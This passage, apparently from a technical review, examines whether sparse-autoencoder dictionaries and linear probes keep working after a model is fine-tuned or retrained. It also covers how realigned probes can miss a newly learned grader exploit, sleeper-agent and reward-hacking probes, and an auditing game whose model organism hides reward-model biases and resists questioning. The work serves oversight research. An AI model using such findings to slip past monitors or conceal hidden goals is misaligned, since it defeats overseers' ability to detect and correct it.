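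The hypothesis passed, but the threshold for the explained ratio is easy to meet because Galichin and colleagues picked tokens on which the two versions differ a lot, which makes the denominator large. At a ratio of 0.3 to 0.7, the remaining error is still 30% to 70% as large as the whole change from fine-tuning on those tokens. The dictionary presumably makes much of this error on any activation, but part of it could be a new feature that the dictionary misses. Comparing the dictionary's error on the chat and base activations of the same token would help separate the two.

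The intersection ratio could also be low because a new direction displaced old latents from the top 100. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that a low ratio could reflect poor representation, but rule this out because the FVU rose so little. However, the FVU is averaged over all tokens, and the intersection ratio covers only the most changed ones.

Galichin and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from refusal, chat models' tendency to decline harmful requests. Earlier work had found that a single direction largely controls it. They computed this direction in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B as the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones. They then picked the latents of the base dictionary that responded most selectively to harmful instructions in the chat model, and found the combination closest to the refusal direction. With 64 latents, the cosine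 similarity between the two was 0.51. It was 0.34 with latents picked the same way in the base model, and only 5 of the 64 were on both lists.

The combination also affected behaviour. Removing it from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe responses to 100 harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the true refusal direction did. Adding it made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests. The combination built from the base model's list had much weaker effects: removing it left about 70% of responses safe, and adding it caused refusals less than 5% of the time.

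This is good evidence that someone could use the old dictionary's latents to find and control a behaviour that fine-tuning had introduced. But with a cosine of 0.51, those 64 latents account for only about 26% of the direction's squared length. The researchers also knew what they were looking for and had harmful prompts ready. Someone without that knowledge would have seen dozens of latents become active together, each with a label from the base model.

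### Similar activations, different latents

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, made a smaller-scale comparison. He fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks, using 2,000 examples for three of them and 50 for the fourth. Before and after fine-tuning, he ran held-out examples through the model and the dictionary published for the original version. He then computed the cosine between the old and new activations, and between the old and new lists of latent strengths. The results below are for the widest dictionary at the end of training.

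| Fine-tuning task | Activations, layer 7 | Latents, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that the stable activations hide substantial rewriting. The two columns conflict less than they appear to, because the cosine between whole activations can miss a large change in a small part of them. Suppose an activation has a part of length 3 that is the same on every token and a part of length 1 that varies with the text. If fine-tuning rotates the varying part until its cosine with the original is 0.6, the cosine between the whole activations is still (9 + 0.6)/10 = 0.96. The dictionary's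 constant term can absorb the fixed part, so the latents can represent the part that changed.

A cosine of 0.96 between old and new activations doesn't guarantee that old readings still hold. But the low cosine between latents doesn't show that the model learned anything new, because it would also fall if existing features changed strength, or if small shifts pushed many latents across their thresholds. Chopra measured how much the latents changed but not how well they reconstructed the new activations, so his results are about as consistent with drift in existing features as with new features.

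Chopra also looked up the labels of the latents that switched on or off most often. At layer 22, 4 of the 10 latents had labels about code after training on sentence implication, as did 5 of the 20 after training on school mathematics, though neither task involves programming. He takes this as a sign that fine-tuning disturbs unrelated features. But the samples are small, and the labels describe the model before fine-tuning, so the "code" latents may have started responding to something else, such as the rigid format of the training examples.

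A study of mathematics fine-tuning also supports the reuse view. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 worked solutions and applied the same dictionary to the model before and after. The 100 latents that changed most accounted for 25% of the total change. The model's accuracy on mathematics fell quickly when the researchers zeroed the most changed latents, but not when they zeroed random ones.

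They then put worked solutions in the original model's prompt instead of fine-tuning it. Of the 100 latents that this shifted most, 57 were also among the 100 that fine-tuning shifted most. Examples in the prompt therefore moved the original model part of the way towards the fine-tuned state, which is hard to explain if fine-tuning works mainly by adding features. However, their method measures only changes in the latents, not in the reconstruction error, where a feature missing from the dictionary would mostly appear.

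### Reinforcement learning, reasoning and further pretraining

The studies so far mostly concern fine-tuning on examples, but many of the problems auditors worry about, including the grader exploit in the toy example, come from reinforcement learning. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods directly by training Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B each way on the same mathematics data. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to imitate worked solutions, while reinforcement learning rewarded them for correct final answers.

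To compare the models produced by supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with their base models, they used crosscoders, dictionaries trained on two models at once with a separate decoder for each. For every latent, they divided the length of its decoder vector in the tuned model by the sum of its lengths in both models. A value near 0.5 means both models use the latent about equally, and a value near 1 means almost only the tuned model uses it. Most latents were near 0.5 under either method. Supervised fine-tuning also produced a substantial number above 0.8, and others near 0 that the tuned model had almost stopped using. Reinforcement learning produced few at either extreme. The same contrast appeared in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

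On this evidence, an old dictionary should cover a model better after reinforcement learning than after imitation of worked solutions. However, the measure compares only lengths, so a latent can score 0.5 even if its direction has changed. The reward was also simple, since the model got credit only for correct answers to mathematics problems. Learning about the grader would help such a model less than it would help a model that spends hours on a coding task with tests it can manipulate.

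When a tool is fitted may also matter. Shi and colleagues trained a crosscoder at five points in each training run and compared the 50 latents most specific to the tuned model at each point. Many of the early latents stayed on the list during supervised fine-tuning, but during reinforcement learning, lists from consecutive points had almost nothing in common until late in training. They infer that reinforcement learning keeps reorganising features. If so, a tool fitted halfway through a run could soon be stale. But reinforcement learning produced so few strongly specific latents that its top 50 probably included many borderline ones, whose ranking could change by chance. Shi and colleagues also note that separately trained crosscoders may number their latents differently, which makes any overlap between them hard to interpret.

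One study identified a small set of latents (50 in the 4B model, 16 in the 7B) that reinforcement learning had strengthened across five question-answering tasks. Boosting these latents in the base models corrected 12.5% to 55.6% of the wrong answers tested, depending on the model and the task. This suggests the base models already had much of what they needed to answer correctly. However, the test used only questions that the base model got wrong and the trained model got right. The base model's score on these questions started at zero, so no disturbance could lower it, and on multiple-choice questions some changed answers will be right by luck.

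Work on reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, also points to reuse. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. They found a direction in the activations of the base model Llama 3.1 8B that causes backtracking when added to a reasoning model fine-tuned from that base, but not when added to the base model itself. The direction existed before the update but acquired a new effect, so a tool built on the base model could detect it without showing what it now does. Ward and colleagues think several directions are involved, and say this one only partly explains the behaviour.

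*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) argues that reasoning models reuse abilities their base models already have. But it used new dictionaries, trained on about 430,000 sentences of reasoning from the reasoning models, with only three latents active per sentence. The study therefore doesn't show whether a dictionary made for the base model would have identified the same reasoning steps.

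Even when an old dictionary seems to cover reasoning, its latents may be tracking something shallower, such as typical wording. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports that such wording better explains many of the latents that distinguish reasoning from other text. If a behaviour usually comes with a particular word, a sparse code can represent the word with one latent and drop the rest of the behaviour, which is spread over many directions. The latent will then separate reasoning from other text very well while carrying no information about the reasoning itself.

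The clearest evidence that training adds features comes from pretraining. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) compared saved versions of three models with about 1 billion parameters each (Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM). It measured how much each latent contributed to choosing the right verb form for a subject, and how that contribution was divided among the versions. In Pythia, accuracy on this task was stable between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training, but one latent, which detects prepositions, had 99% of its effect in the later version, and another, for compound nouns, had practically all of its effect in the earlier one. In OLMo, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the activations kept changing up to 3 trillion.

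A steady benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that the features behind it are the same. Bayazit and colleagues measured how much latents matter for one task, so a latent that gained importance may have existed earlier without contributing to that task. They also compared model versions separated by much more training than most updates involve. The training data grew about 70-fold between those versions, from 4 billion to 286 billion tokens, whereas further pretraining of a finished model usually increases it by a small fraction.

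### What the transfer tests leave out

Most of this evidence is about features that are often active. The early transfer tests used the Pile, and Galichin and colleagues measured FVU on web text and ordinary chat logs. A feature for exploiting graders would rarely or never be active on such text, so missing it would barely change the average. An auditor therefore can't tell from a 2 to 3% rise in FVU whether the dictionary covers everything the update changed or misses the one change they care about.

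The refusal experiment avoids this problem by using prompts that bring out the behaviour. But refusal is common in chat models, and it draws on abilities that help predict ordinary text, such as recognising that a request is harmful. Pretraining is less likely to produce a ready-made feature for a particular grader's weaknesses. It could still produce related features for the model to reuse, since the web has plenty of text about cheating and software tests, but we can't infer from refusal whether this happens.

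The dictionary-transfer studies described here also used models and updates that are small by current standards. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, and some of the updates used a few thousand examples or fewer. Larger updates have more opportunity to add features. Larger models may need fewer additions because pretraining has already given them more features, but the little evidence available suggests the opposite. Shi and colleagues found more version-specific latents in the 7B model than in the 4B model, although the two come from different generations of Qwen, so size may not be the cause.

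### Retuning a dictionary or moving it to another model

If an old dictionary fits poorly, retuning it takes far less data than training a new one. In the 2024 tests on Mistral-7B, researchers trained the base model's dictionary further on 5 million activations from the chat model. The retuned dictionary matched the fidelity of one trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, 160 times as much data. It also used fewer latents per token and handled the unusually long activations that the original could not.

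The researchers did not check whether the retuned latents were as easy to interpret, and they ran the chat model on text from the Pile instead of conversations. With so little data, the choice of text matters a lot. A feature active on one token in 100,000 would appear about 50 times in 5 million tokens and 8,000 times in 800 million, but a feature active only when the model is working on a graded coding task might not appear in either sample. Retuning on general text can therefore restore the dictionary's average performance without giving it a latent for the new behaviour.

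A better fit to the updated model also doesn't make a dictionary more useful for every purpose. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to tell AI-written text from human text. Using the same documents, they retuned one set of published dictionaries to this detector and another set to the original model. They then trained simple classifiers on the latents from each set. The detector's dictionaries left 3 to 5% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11 to 15% for the original model's dictionaries.

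On documents like those in the training data, the detector's dictionaries also gave the better classifier, with an F1 score (which combines missed detections and false alarms) of 97.5 against 92.6. On a test set from different sources, their classifier did worse, scoring 76.1 against 92.2. The fine-tuned detector itself scored only 75.2 on that set, so its dictionaries had accurately reproduced a model that generalised badly.

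Because the model and the dictionary changed together, this experiment doesn't show that an old dictionary works better on a new model than a new dictionary does. The dictionaries that reproduce the detector's weaknesses are the right ones for auditing it. If the aim is to classify text, however, the original model's features may be more reliable than those of its fine-tuned successor, which is a reason to keep the old model and its dictionary. The low FVU was also a poor guide to quality. The detector's activations needed fewer latents, as few as 7 per token at the deepest layer tested against 74 in the original model, which suggests that they were easier to reconstruct.

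Sometimes the new model has a different size, so the old dictionary won't even run on it. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, get around this with two affine maps, each a matrix multiplication plus a constant. One map turns the small model's activations into approximations of the large model's, and the other goes the opposite way. To use the small model's dictionary on the large model, they map an activation down, encode and decode it, and map the result back up. These steps combine into a new dictionary for the large model:

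W′ = W·P↓

D′ = P↑·D

W and D are the old encoder and decoder matrices, the matrix P↓ maps down, and the matrix P↑ maps up. The constant terms transfer similarly.

When Chen and colleagues moved a dictionary from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B without further training, it left 21% to 42% of the variance in the larger model's activations unexplained. Some of this loss is unavoidable because the larger model's activations have more dimensions. If the smaller model's activations have 2,000 dimensions and the larger model's have 3,000, the transferred dictionary cannot read or write along at least 1,000 of the larger model's dimensions, however many latents it has, so it misses any feature that lies entirely within them.

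The transferred dictionary works better as a starting point for training. In a pair of small Pythia models, training from it took 30 to 50% less computation than training from scratch to reach about 90% explained variance, including the computation used to fit the maps. For small dictionaries, fitting the maps took more computation than it saved.

Chen and colleagues also found that latents for structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently between models, while latents for meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. In a separate test, they took directions that make Gemma 2 2B answer in a given language and mapped them to the 9B model. The mapped directions worked for only some languages and tended to work better for the more common ones. If rare behaviours follow the same pattern, a transferred dictionary will be least reliable for the features that are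 hardest for an auditor to find in other ways.

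## Probes that have drifted, and probes nobody has built

When an auditor reuses a dictionary on a new version of a model, thousands of latents can go wrong at once, and few of them have tests. Probes are easier to check because each has one named target and usually a labelled dataset. Researchers can therefore count how often an update breaks a probe, and they have found ways to repair broken probes without new labels. But these counts and repairs cover only properties that someone had already chosen to monitor.

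### How often an update breaks a probe

The most systematic count comes from Duan, who trained linear probes on two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, froze the probes, and tested them after twelve kinds of update. Five of the updates were forms of quantization. The other seven used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small additional matrices (an adapter) instead of the original weights. Six of these came from three adapters, one each for general instruction following, refusing unsafe requests, and rewriting text to remove personal information. Duan tested each adapter both as an add-on and merged into the model's weights. The seventh, QLoRA, trained a refusal adapter on top of a quantized model.

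One combination of model, monitored property, update, layer and training subsample is a cell. Two models, four properties, twelve updates, six layers and five subsamples make 2,880 cells. Three of the quantized versions were not available for Gemma, which left 2,520. The score in each cell is the AUC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher probe score than a random negative one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. Duan fixed two definitions before the full run:

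big drop: AUC after the update − AUC before ≤ −0.05

operational failure: AUC after the update < 0.70

A cell counted only if the probe had an AUC of at least 0.75 before the update, and every completed cell passed.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization to 8 or 4 bits (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
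| Quantization of weights and activations (W8A8) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Duan's interpretation is that quantization methods are designed to preserve what the model computes, while nothing in fine-tuning constrains the internal coordinates to stay in place. The two can also interact. Quantizing to 4 bits did almost no harm by itself, but training an adapter on a 4-bit model did the most harm.

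The 1,680 fine-tuning cells represent far fewer independent events. They come from four adapters for each of two models, merging an adapter made almost no difference to which probes failed, and the five training subsamples overlap heavily. Duan retrained the safety adapter with three random seeds, and the median loss varied by at most 0.024, so a single odd training run doesn't explain the pattern. Still, the 43% figure is for these adapters at one strength of training, and a longer or gentler run could give a very different result.

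The monitored property mattered about as much as the update:

| Monitored property | Median change in AUC | Median change in recall at 1% false alarms | Big drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | −0.089 | −0.067 | 57.1% |
| Harmful requests | −0.024 | −0.100 | 35.9% |
| High-stakes situations | −0.014 | −0.117 | 21.0% |
| Unsafe prompts against safe lookalikes | −0.005 | −0.033 | 7.9% |

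These percentages include the quantized models, where hardly any probes failed. Only 16 of the quantization cells had a big drop, so at least 82% of the personal-information probes on fine-tuned models must have had one. For the most stable property, at most 12% of the probes on fine-tuned models did.

The recall column is closer to how a deployed monitor works, because a company can't review a large share of harmless traffic. The high-stakes probe lost little AUC, but its recall at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by about 12 percentage points. The drop may be larger in practice, because measuring recall at a fixed false-alarm rate allows the cut-off to change, while a frozen monitor keeps its old cut-off.

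Duan calls the most stable monitor "refusal-compliance" and finds it surprising that refusal training left it intact. This is less surprising than the name suggests, because the probe detects a property of the request. It separates unsafe prompts from safe ones that sound similar, and a model can learn to refuse more often without changing how it represents those prompts. Privacy training, by contrast, did the most damage to the personal-information probe. An auditor therefore can't tell from the purpose of an update whether the matching probe will still work afterward.

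### Old probes that keep working

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports much less damage, even after heavier training. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1. The probes separated unsafe prompts from safe lookalikes in XSTest, the same 450 prompts used for Duan's most stable monitor. Their AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. On a second set of prompts, not used in training, it changed by between −0.015 and +0.053.

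Tsatsos found that the representation had still moved, with the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turning by 17 to 35 degrees. If turning were the only cause of loss, and both classes formed round clouds of equal size, a frozen probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation between them after a turn of θ, or 87% at 30 degrees. On the reasoning models the probes kept 88% to 98%, more than the angle predicts in all four families, probably because a linear score depends only on the part of the activation along the probe's direction w, so movement at right angles to w does not change the score. The size of the angle did not predict the change in AUC, so a large rotation alone does not show that a probe is stale.

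A probe's decisions can change even when its AUC is stable, because AUC measures how well the probe ranks prompts, not how well a particular cut-off works. At their default cut-off, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of benign but alarming prompts in the base models and 38% to 68% in the reasoning models.

The closest result in Duan's benchmark is the 7.9% for the same prompts, which agrees fairly well with this one. Bakker and Louizos, who also used XSTest, got a different result in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B and 7B to refuse, using only 256 or 512 examples, and ordinary probes lost 0.08 to 0.10 AUC on the smaller model and 0.05 to 0.08 on the larger. The choice of layer might explain the difference. Tsatsos picked the layer where the training prompts were easiest to separate, while Bakker and Louizos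 averaged over six fixed layers, some of them early. Tsatsos also averaged each activation over the last eight tokens and always tested on types of prompt that the probe had not seen. Nobody has varied these choices one at a time, so it isn't clear which of them protects a probe.

Reinforcement learning may change activations less. Tsatsos left it out because, in the reinforcement-learning checkpoints available for his base models, the cosine between old and new activations was at least 0.9998 on each prompt. He reasoned that such small changes couldn't test whether a probe still works after an update. But even a cosine of 0.9998 allows a new component about 2% as long as the whole activation.

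There is little evidence on how well probes hold up during pretraining, and the results vary with the kind of probe. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes on early checkpoints to predict how well the model would do on benchmarks. One design, trained at step 200,000, still had an AUC of about 0.75 at the final checkpoint. Another design learns adjustments to the model's weight matrices, and its AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints as those matrices changed.

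Whether an old probe still works also depends on whether the property existed before the update. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions. The direction separating true from false statements was very similar in both, and the base model's direction could still steer the post-trained model. The refusal direction differed between the two, and the base model's version had limited effect in the post-trained model, although the post-trained model's version worked in the base model. Base models have to track truth to predict text, but they largely learn to refuse users afterwards. Duan's models were chat models that already refused, so his benchmark contains no update of this kind.

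### Whether the signal moved or disappeared

Probes retrained on the updated activations recovered most of the AUC that the frozen probes had lost. Across the 42 cells Duan measured, the median recovery was 0.981, where recovery is the fraction of the lost AUC that retraining restored. For example, if a probe's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.80 after the update and its replacement reached 0.898, the recovery would be 0.98.

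High recovery after retraining doesn't prove that a feature moved to a new direction, because the retrained probe can use a different cue that happens to separate the same prompts. The difference hardly matters to an auditor who only needs a working monitor.

Duan treats retraining a probe as a way to diagnose the problem rather than fix it, because a deployed monitor has no labelled activations from the updated model. The lack of labels is an obstacle mainly when they describe the model's own response, since the updated model will respond differently and someone has to label the new responses. Labels that describe the prompt still apply. In Duan's small check on responses, covering 12 cells, probes lost 0.082 of AUC, against 0.030 for probes on prompts, which suggests that response probes are at least as fragile.

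### Realigning a probe without labels

Realignment avoids the labels altogether. It needs both versions of the model and a set of prompts, and it works as follows.

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and the updated version, and record the pair of activations (x, x′) for each.
2. Fit a matrix A so that A·x′ is close to x across the pairs.
3. For each new input, take the updated model's activation x′, compute A·x′, and give the result to the frozen probe:

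score = w·(A·x′) + b

In the toy example of drift, the cheating activation changed from (2.0, 0.3, 0.4) to (1.4, 1.4, 0.4), and the probe's score fell from 0.7 to −1.0. If the update rotated the first two numbers of every activation by 36.5 degrees, ordinary prompts are enough to reveal the rotation, and the fitted A reverses it. The cheating activation becomes roughly (1.96, 0.29, 0.4), which scores 0.67, so the probe detects cheating again even though no prompt in the fitting set involved cheating.

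That last step works only if the update shifted the representations of cheating and ordinary text in the same way. If it shifted only the cheating representation, prompts without cheating would show no change, A would be the identity, and the probe would stay broken. Realigning the probe without labels therefore still requires some idea of which prompts matter.

Duan applied the method to 111 stale cells and repaired all of them. This strongly supports the view that these failures were drift, since a linear map can only rearrange what the updated activation still contains. But the benchmark has 768 big drops, so the result doesn't show how often realignment would work across the whole grid.

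Similar maps can carry a probe between different models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fits an affine map on neutral text. It moves the probe instead of the activation, which comes to the same thing, because

w·(A·x′) = (Aᵀw)·x′

The realigned probe is thus an ordinary linear probe with new weights Aᵀw. An auditor can compute them once and discard the old model.

### Describing activations by their distance from examples

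Bakker and Louizos take a different route that requires no fitted map. They choose a few hundred example prompts, called anchors, and describe every activation by its angle to each anchor's activation:

rᵢ = arccos( x·aᵢ / (‖x‖ ‖aᵢ‖) )

The probe is trained on this list of angles. A local version uses activations from one layer. A global version first joins the activations from several layers into one vector, so the list has the same length for models of any width or depth.

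In Bakker and Louizos's replication of the staleness problem, global anchored probes lost 3 to 4 points of AUC on the fine-tuned 3B model and about 1 point or less on the 7B model, roughly a third and a tenth of what ordinary probes lost. But joining the layers may have helped more than anchoring. Local anchored probes, which have the anchors without the joined layers, did somewhat better than ordinary probes on the 3B model and mostly worse on the 7B model, where they lost 13 points in one setting. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary probe trained on the same six joined layers, which would show how much of the gain comes from joining them.

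Suppose an activation lies at 10 degrees in a plane, with anchors at 0 and 90 degrees, so its angles to them are 10 and 80. An update then rotates everything by 30 degrees. If the auditor reruns the anchor prompts through the updated model, the anchors rotate too and the angles stay at 10 and 80. With the old anchors, they become 40 and 50. Refreshing the anchors should therefore help, and for local probes on the 7B model it cut the worst loss from 13.0 points to 6.7. For the global probes it often made no difference, and on the 3B model with 512 training examples it raised the loss from about 3.5 points to about 6, so fine-tuning evidently doesn't rotate the whole space uniformly.

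The method is mainly meant for moving probes between unrelated models, where ordinary probes perform at chance even if the widths match. In these transfers, the anchored probes kept at least 85% of their above-chance performance on average, but some failed completely. One probe, meant to predict whether a mathematical solution would turn out correct, scored 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, while a probe trained on that model's own activations scored 0.79. The imported probe missed information that was present in the activations, and the method can't show on its own when this has happened.

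### Predicting which probes will fail

An auditor with hundreds of probes may want to know which to check first. Duan trained standard machine-learning models to predict each probe's change in AUC from information available before anyone tests the probe on the updated model. The inputs included the type of update, the layer, the probe's original AUC, the length of its weight vector, and how far apart the two classes were in the old model's activations.

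Past averages can predict much of the variation. If fine-tuning usually harms personal-information probes at layer 12, a table of past averages will rank such probes as risky. Duan therefore compared his predictors with the best of eight such tables. He scored each by the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order of the losses matches the real order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

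| What the predictor had never seen | Best table of averages | Best learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| The particular update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| The monitored property | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| The model | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| The whole family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Duan had required a gain of at least 0.05 in two of the four tests and got it in three. The exception was the test on a new model, which is the case developers face with each new generation. The benchmark included only two models, so there was little to learn from. A correlation of about 0.7 is good enough to decide the order of testing but not to skip a test, and Duan doesn't propose skipping any.

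The predictor estimates the loss on a labelled dataset. It can rank the personal-information probe above the harmfulness probe, but it can't rank a probe that nobody has built, because that probe has no original AUC or weight vector and so isn't in the table.

### What realignment does to something new

None of these studies tests what a repaired probe does when the update has added a feature. The algebra for a simple case is short. Let the old activations x have mean zero and uncorrelated coordinates, each with variance 1. The update adds a new component along a unit vector v:

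x′ = x + c·v

The strength c is independent of x, with mean zero and variance s². Suppose that the alignment prompts elicit the component, and that A is the least-squares map, the one that minimises the average of ‖A·x′ − x‖². Then

A = E[x x′ᵀ] · (E[x′ x′ᵀ])⁻¹ = (I + s²·v·vᵀ)⁻¹

A·v = v / (1 + s²)

The map multiplies the new component by 1/(1 + s²), so a fifth of it remains when s² = 4. This happens because c carries no information about x and so acts as noise in the fit. The map also shrinks old activity along v by the same factor, because it can't separate the two.

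If no alignment prompt elicits the component, c is zero throughout the fitting data and A is the identity. A therefore leaves the new component unchanged whenever it occurs, and the component adds c·(w·v) to the frozen probe's score. Because w was fitted on activations that never contained the component, training gave this term no meaning.

The toy model illustrates both cases. Its grader exploit lay along the third number and gave the activation (0.3, 0.2, 2.0). The shrinking map reduces the third number to 0.4, and without the map it stays at 2.0. The old cheating probe gives that number no weight, so its score is −0.9 either way.

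Now suppose the probe had given the third number a weight of 0.9. The unshrunk exploit would add 1.8 and raise the score to 0.9, so the probe would detect it. The shrunk exploit would add only 0.36, leaving the score at −0.54, and the probe would miss it. Realignment would have removed the only warning the auditor was going to get, although that warning was a false reading in the sense that the probe was never validated for this exploit.

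Real activations vary far more along some directions than others. If the old activations had variance σ² along v, and v is one of their principal axes, the factor becomes σ²/(σ² + s²). Along a direction that the old model barely used, say with σ² = 0.01, a new component with s² = 1 is cut to about 1%. Least squares therefore removes the most from features that are most clearly new. Rare components are cut less because they add little variance. A component that is active at strength 3 on one alignment prompt in a thousand has a variance of only about 0.009, which hardly affects the fit when σ² is 1.

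Which of these applies to Duan's repairs is unclear, because he describes A only as a matrix fitted to paired, unlabelled activations and doesn't name the fitting rule. The choice matters. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* uses ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, and so shrinks new components at least as much. It also tries an orthogonal Procrustes map as a control. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026), which moves one network's classifier onto another's activations, writes that fit, for centred activations, as

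Q* = the matrix that minimises ‖X_B·Q − X_A‖ subject to QᵀQ = I

Such a map can rotate and reflect but can't shrink anything. In the example above, the best Q is the identity whether or not the prompts elicit the new component, so the map leaves that component unchanged.

Measuring angles to old anchors has the same problem. If v is a unit vector at right angles to x and to every old anchor, adding a·v to x lengthens the activation without changing its dot product with any anchor, so every cosine shrinks by the same factor. With ‖x‖ = 4 and a = 3, the factor is 0.8. Any other new direction of the same strength, at right angles to the same vectors, would give the same angles.

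### Targets that nobody chose

No map between the old and updated models can add a concept that the old probes didn't cover. Four old probes become four realigned probes, each giving one score. An auditor can also measure combinations of the four, since a weighted sum of probe directions gives the same weighted sum of scores, but can't measure a concept whose direction is perpendicular to all four. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) tests both cases. It aligns models only on the few dimensions that the old probes read, and its held-out concepts include two random combinations of the old probes and one direction perpendicular to all of them.

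The best reason for optimism is that a probe may detect more than its labels suggest. Tsatsos describes 2024 work by Anthropic researchers on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears and then do harm. A direction computed from one pair of contrasting prompts carried over between sleeper agents with different hidden goals, even though nobody had labelled those goals for the probe, as long as the agents came from the same base model. He also cites 2026 work by Bergen and colleagues in which probes for reward hacking, trained on synthetic examples, transferred to evaluation tasks they had not been trained on. But there, someone had already decided to look for reward hacking, and the model stayed the same.

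Such breadth may be limited. The sleeper agents shared a base model and a training recipe, which may have made their defection look alike internally. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* tested whether activations reveal a misaligned action before the model takes it. On Llama, the features identified the domain of the prompt almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999. The best probe for what the model would do next reached 0.801 and was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. In five of six domain pairings, probes trained in one domain gave no gain in the other. A probe meant to detect misconduct in general may instead detect the settings in which its builders had seen misconduct.

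A developer who fine-tunes a coding model could therefore realign Duan's four monitors, restore their old AUC on their old prompts, and still get no warning that the model had learned to exploit its grader.

Once someone has caught the behaviour, building the missing probe may take only a few examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes for spam and honesty with between one and ten positive examples. With so few positives, adding many negative examples worked better on average than keeping the classes balanced. Having a language model write additional positives helped about as much as doubling the real ones, up to a point. Negatives are easy to collect because almost any ordinary transcript will do, but the first positive example has to come from somewhere other than the old probes.

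## Audits in which a dictionary missed or caught a trained-in behaviour

Researchers test whether auditors can find a hidden goal without labelled examples of it by giving them a model organism. This is a model trained to have a known flaw, which the auditors aren't told about. Several groups have audited the same model organism, or a copy of it, with different tools. Their results are the closest thing to a controlled test of what happens when training adds a behaviour that a dictionary was never fitted to.

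### A model trained to please its reward model

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built a model from Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden aim of scoring well with its reward model, the model that grades answers during reinforcement learning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of training. First, the model read a corpus that included synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which lists 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and others are dangerous, such as a dislike of answers that tell people to see a doctor. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

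The remaining biases show whether the model learned a general aim or only a list of habits. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and held out five biases in the same way. Training on the other biases made their model show the held-out ones more often too, although it had only read about those. This is hard to explain unless a shared idea, roughly "reward models like this", connects the behaviours. An auditor wins the game by finding that idea rather than by listing odd habits.

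In the replication, an automated interviewer could get confessions until Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model to resist such questioning. The confession rate then fell to nearly zero, even when the interviewer already knew the secret or wrote the start of the model's answer.

### Two dictionaries fitted to different text

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken and colleagues (2025) gave the original model to an AI agent that could chat with it, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent won 13% of the time under conditions they consider realistic. Agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, so Bricken and colleagues also ran many in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. The interpretability tools and the training-data search were key to winning.

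According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents could succeed with a dictionary trained on the same data as the flawed model, but failed with one trained on a corpus that left out the synthetic documents. Neither the 13% nor the 42% is a comparison of the two dictionaries, so it is unclear how much the agents' success differed between them.

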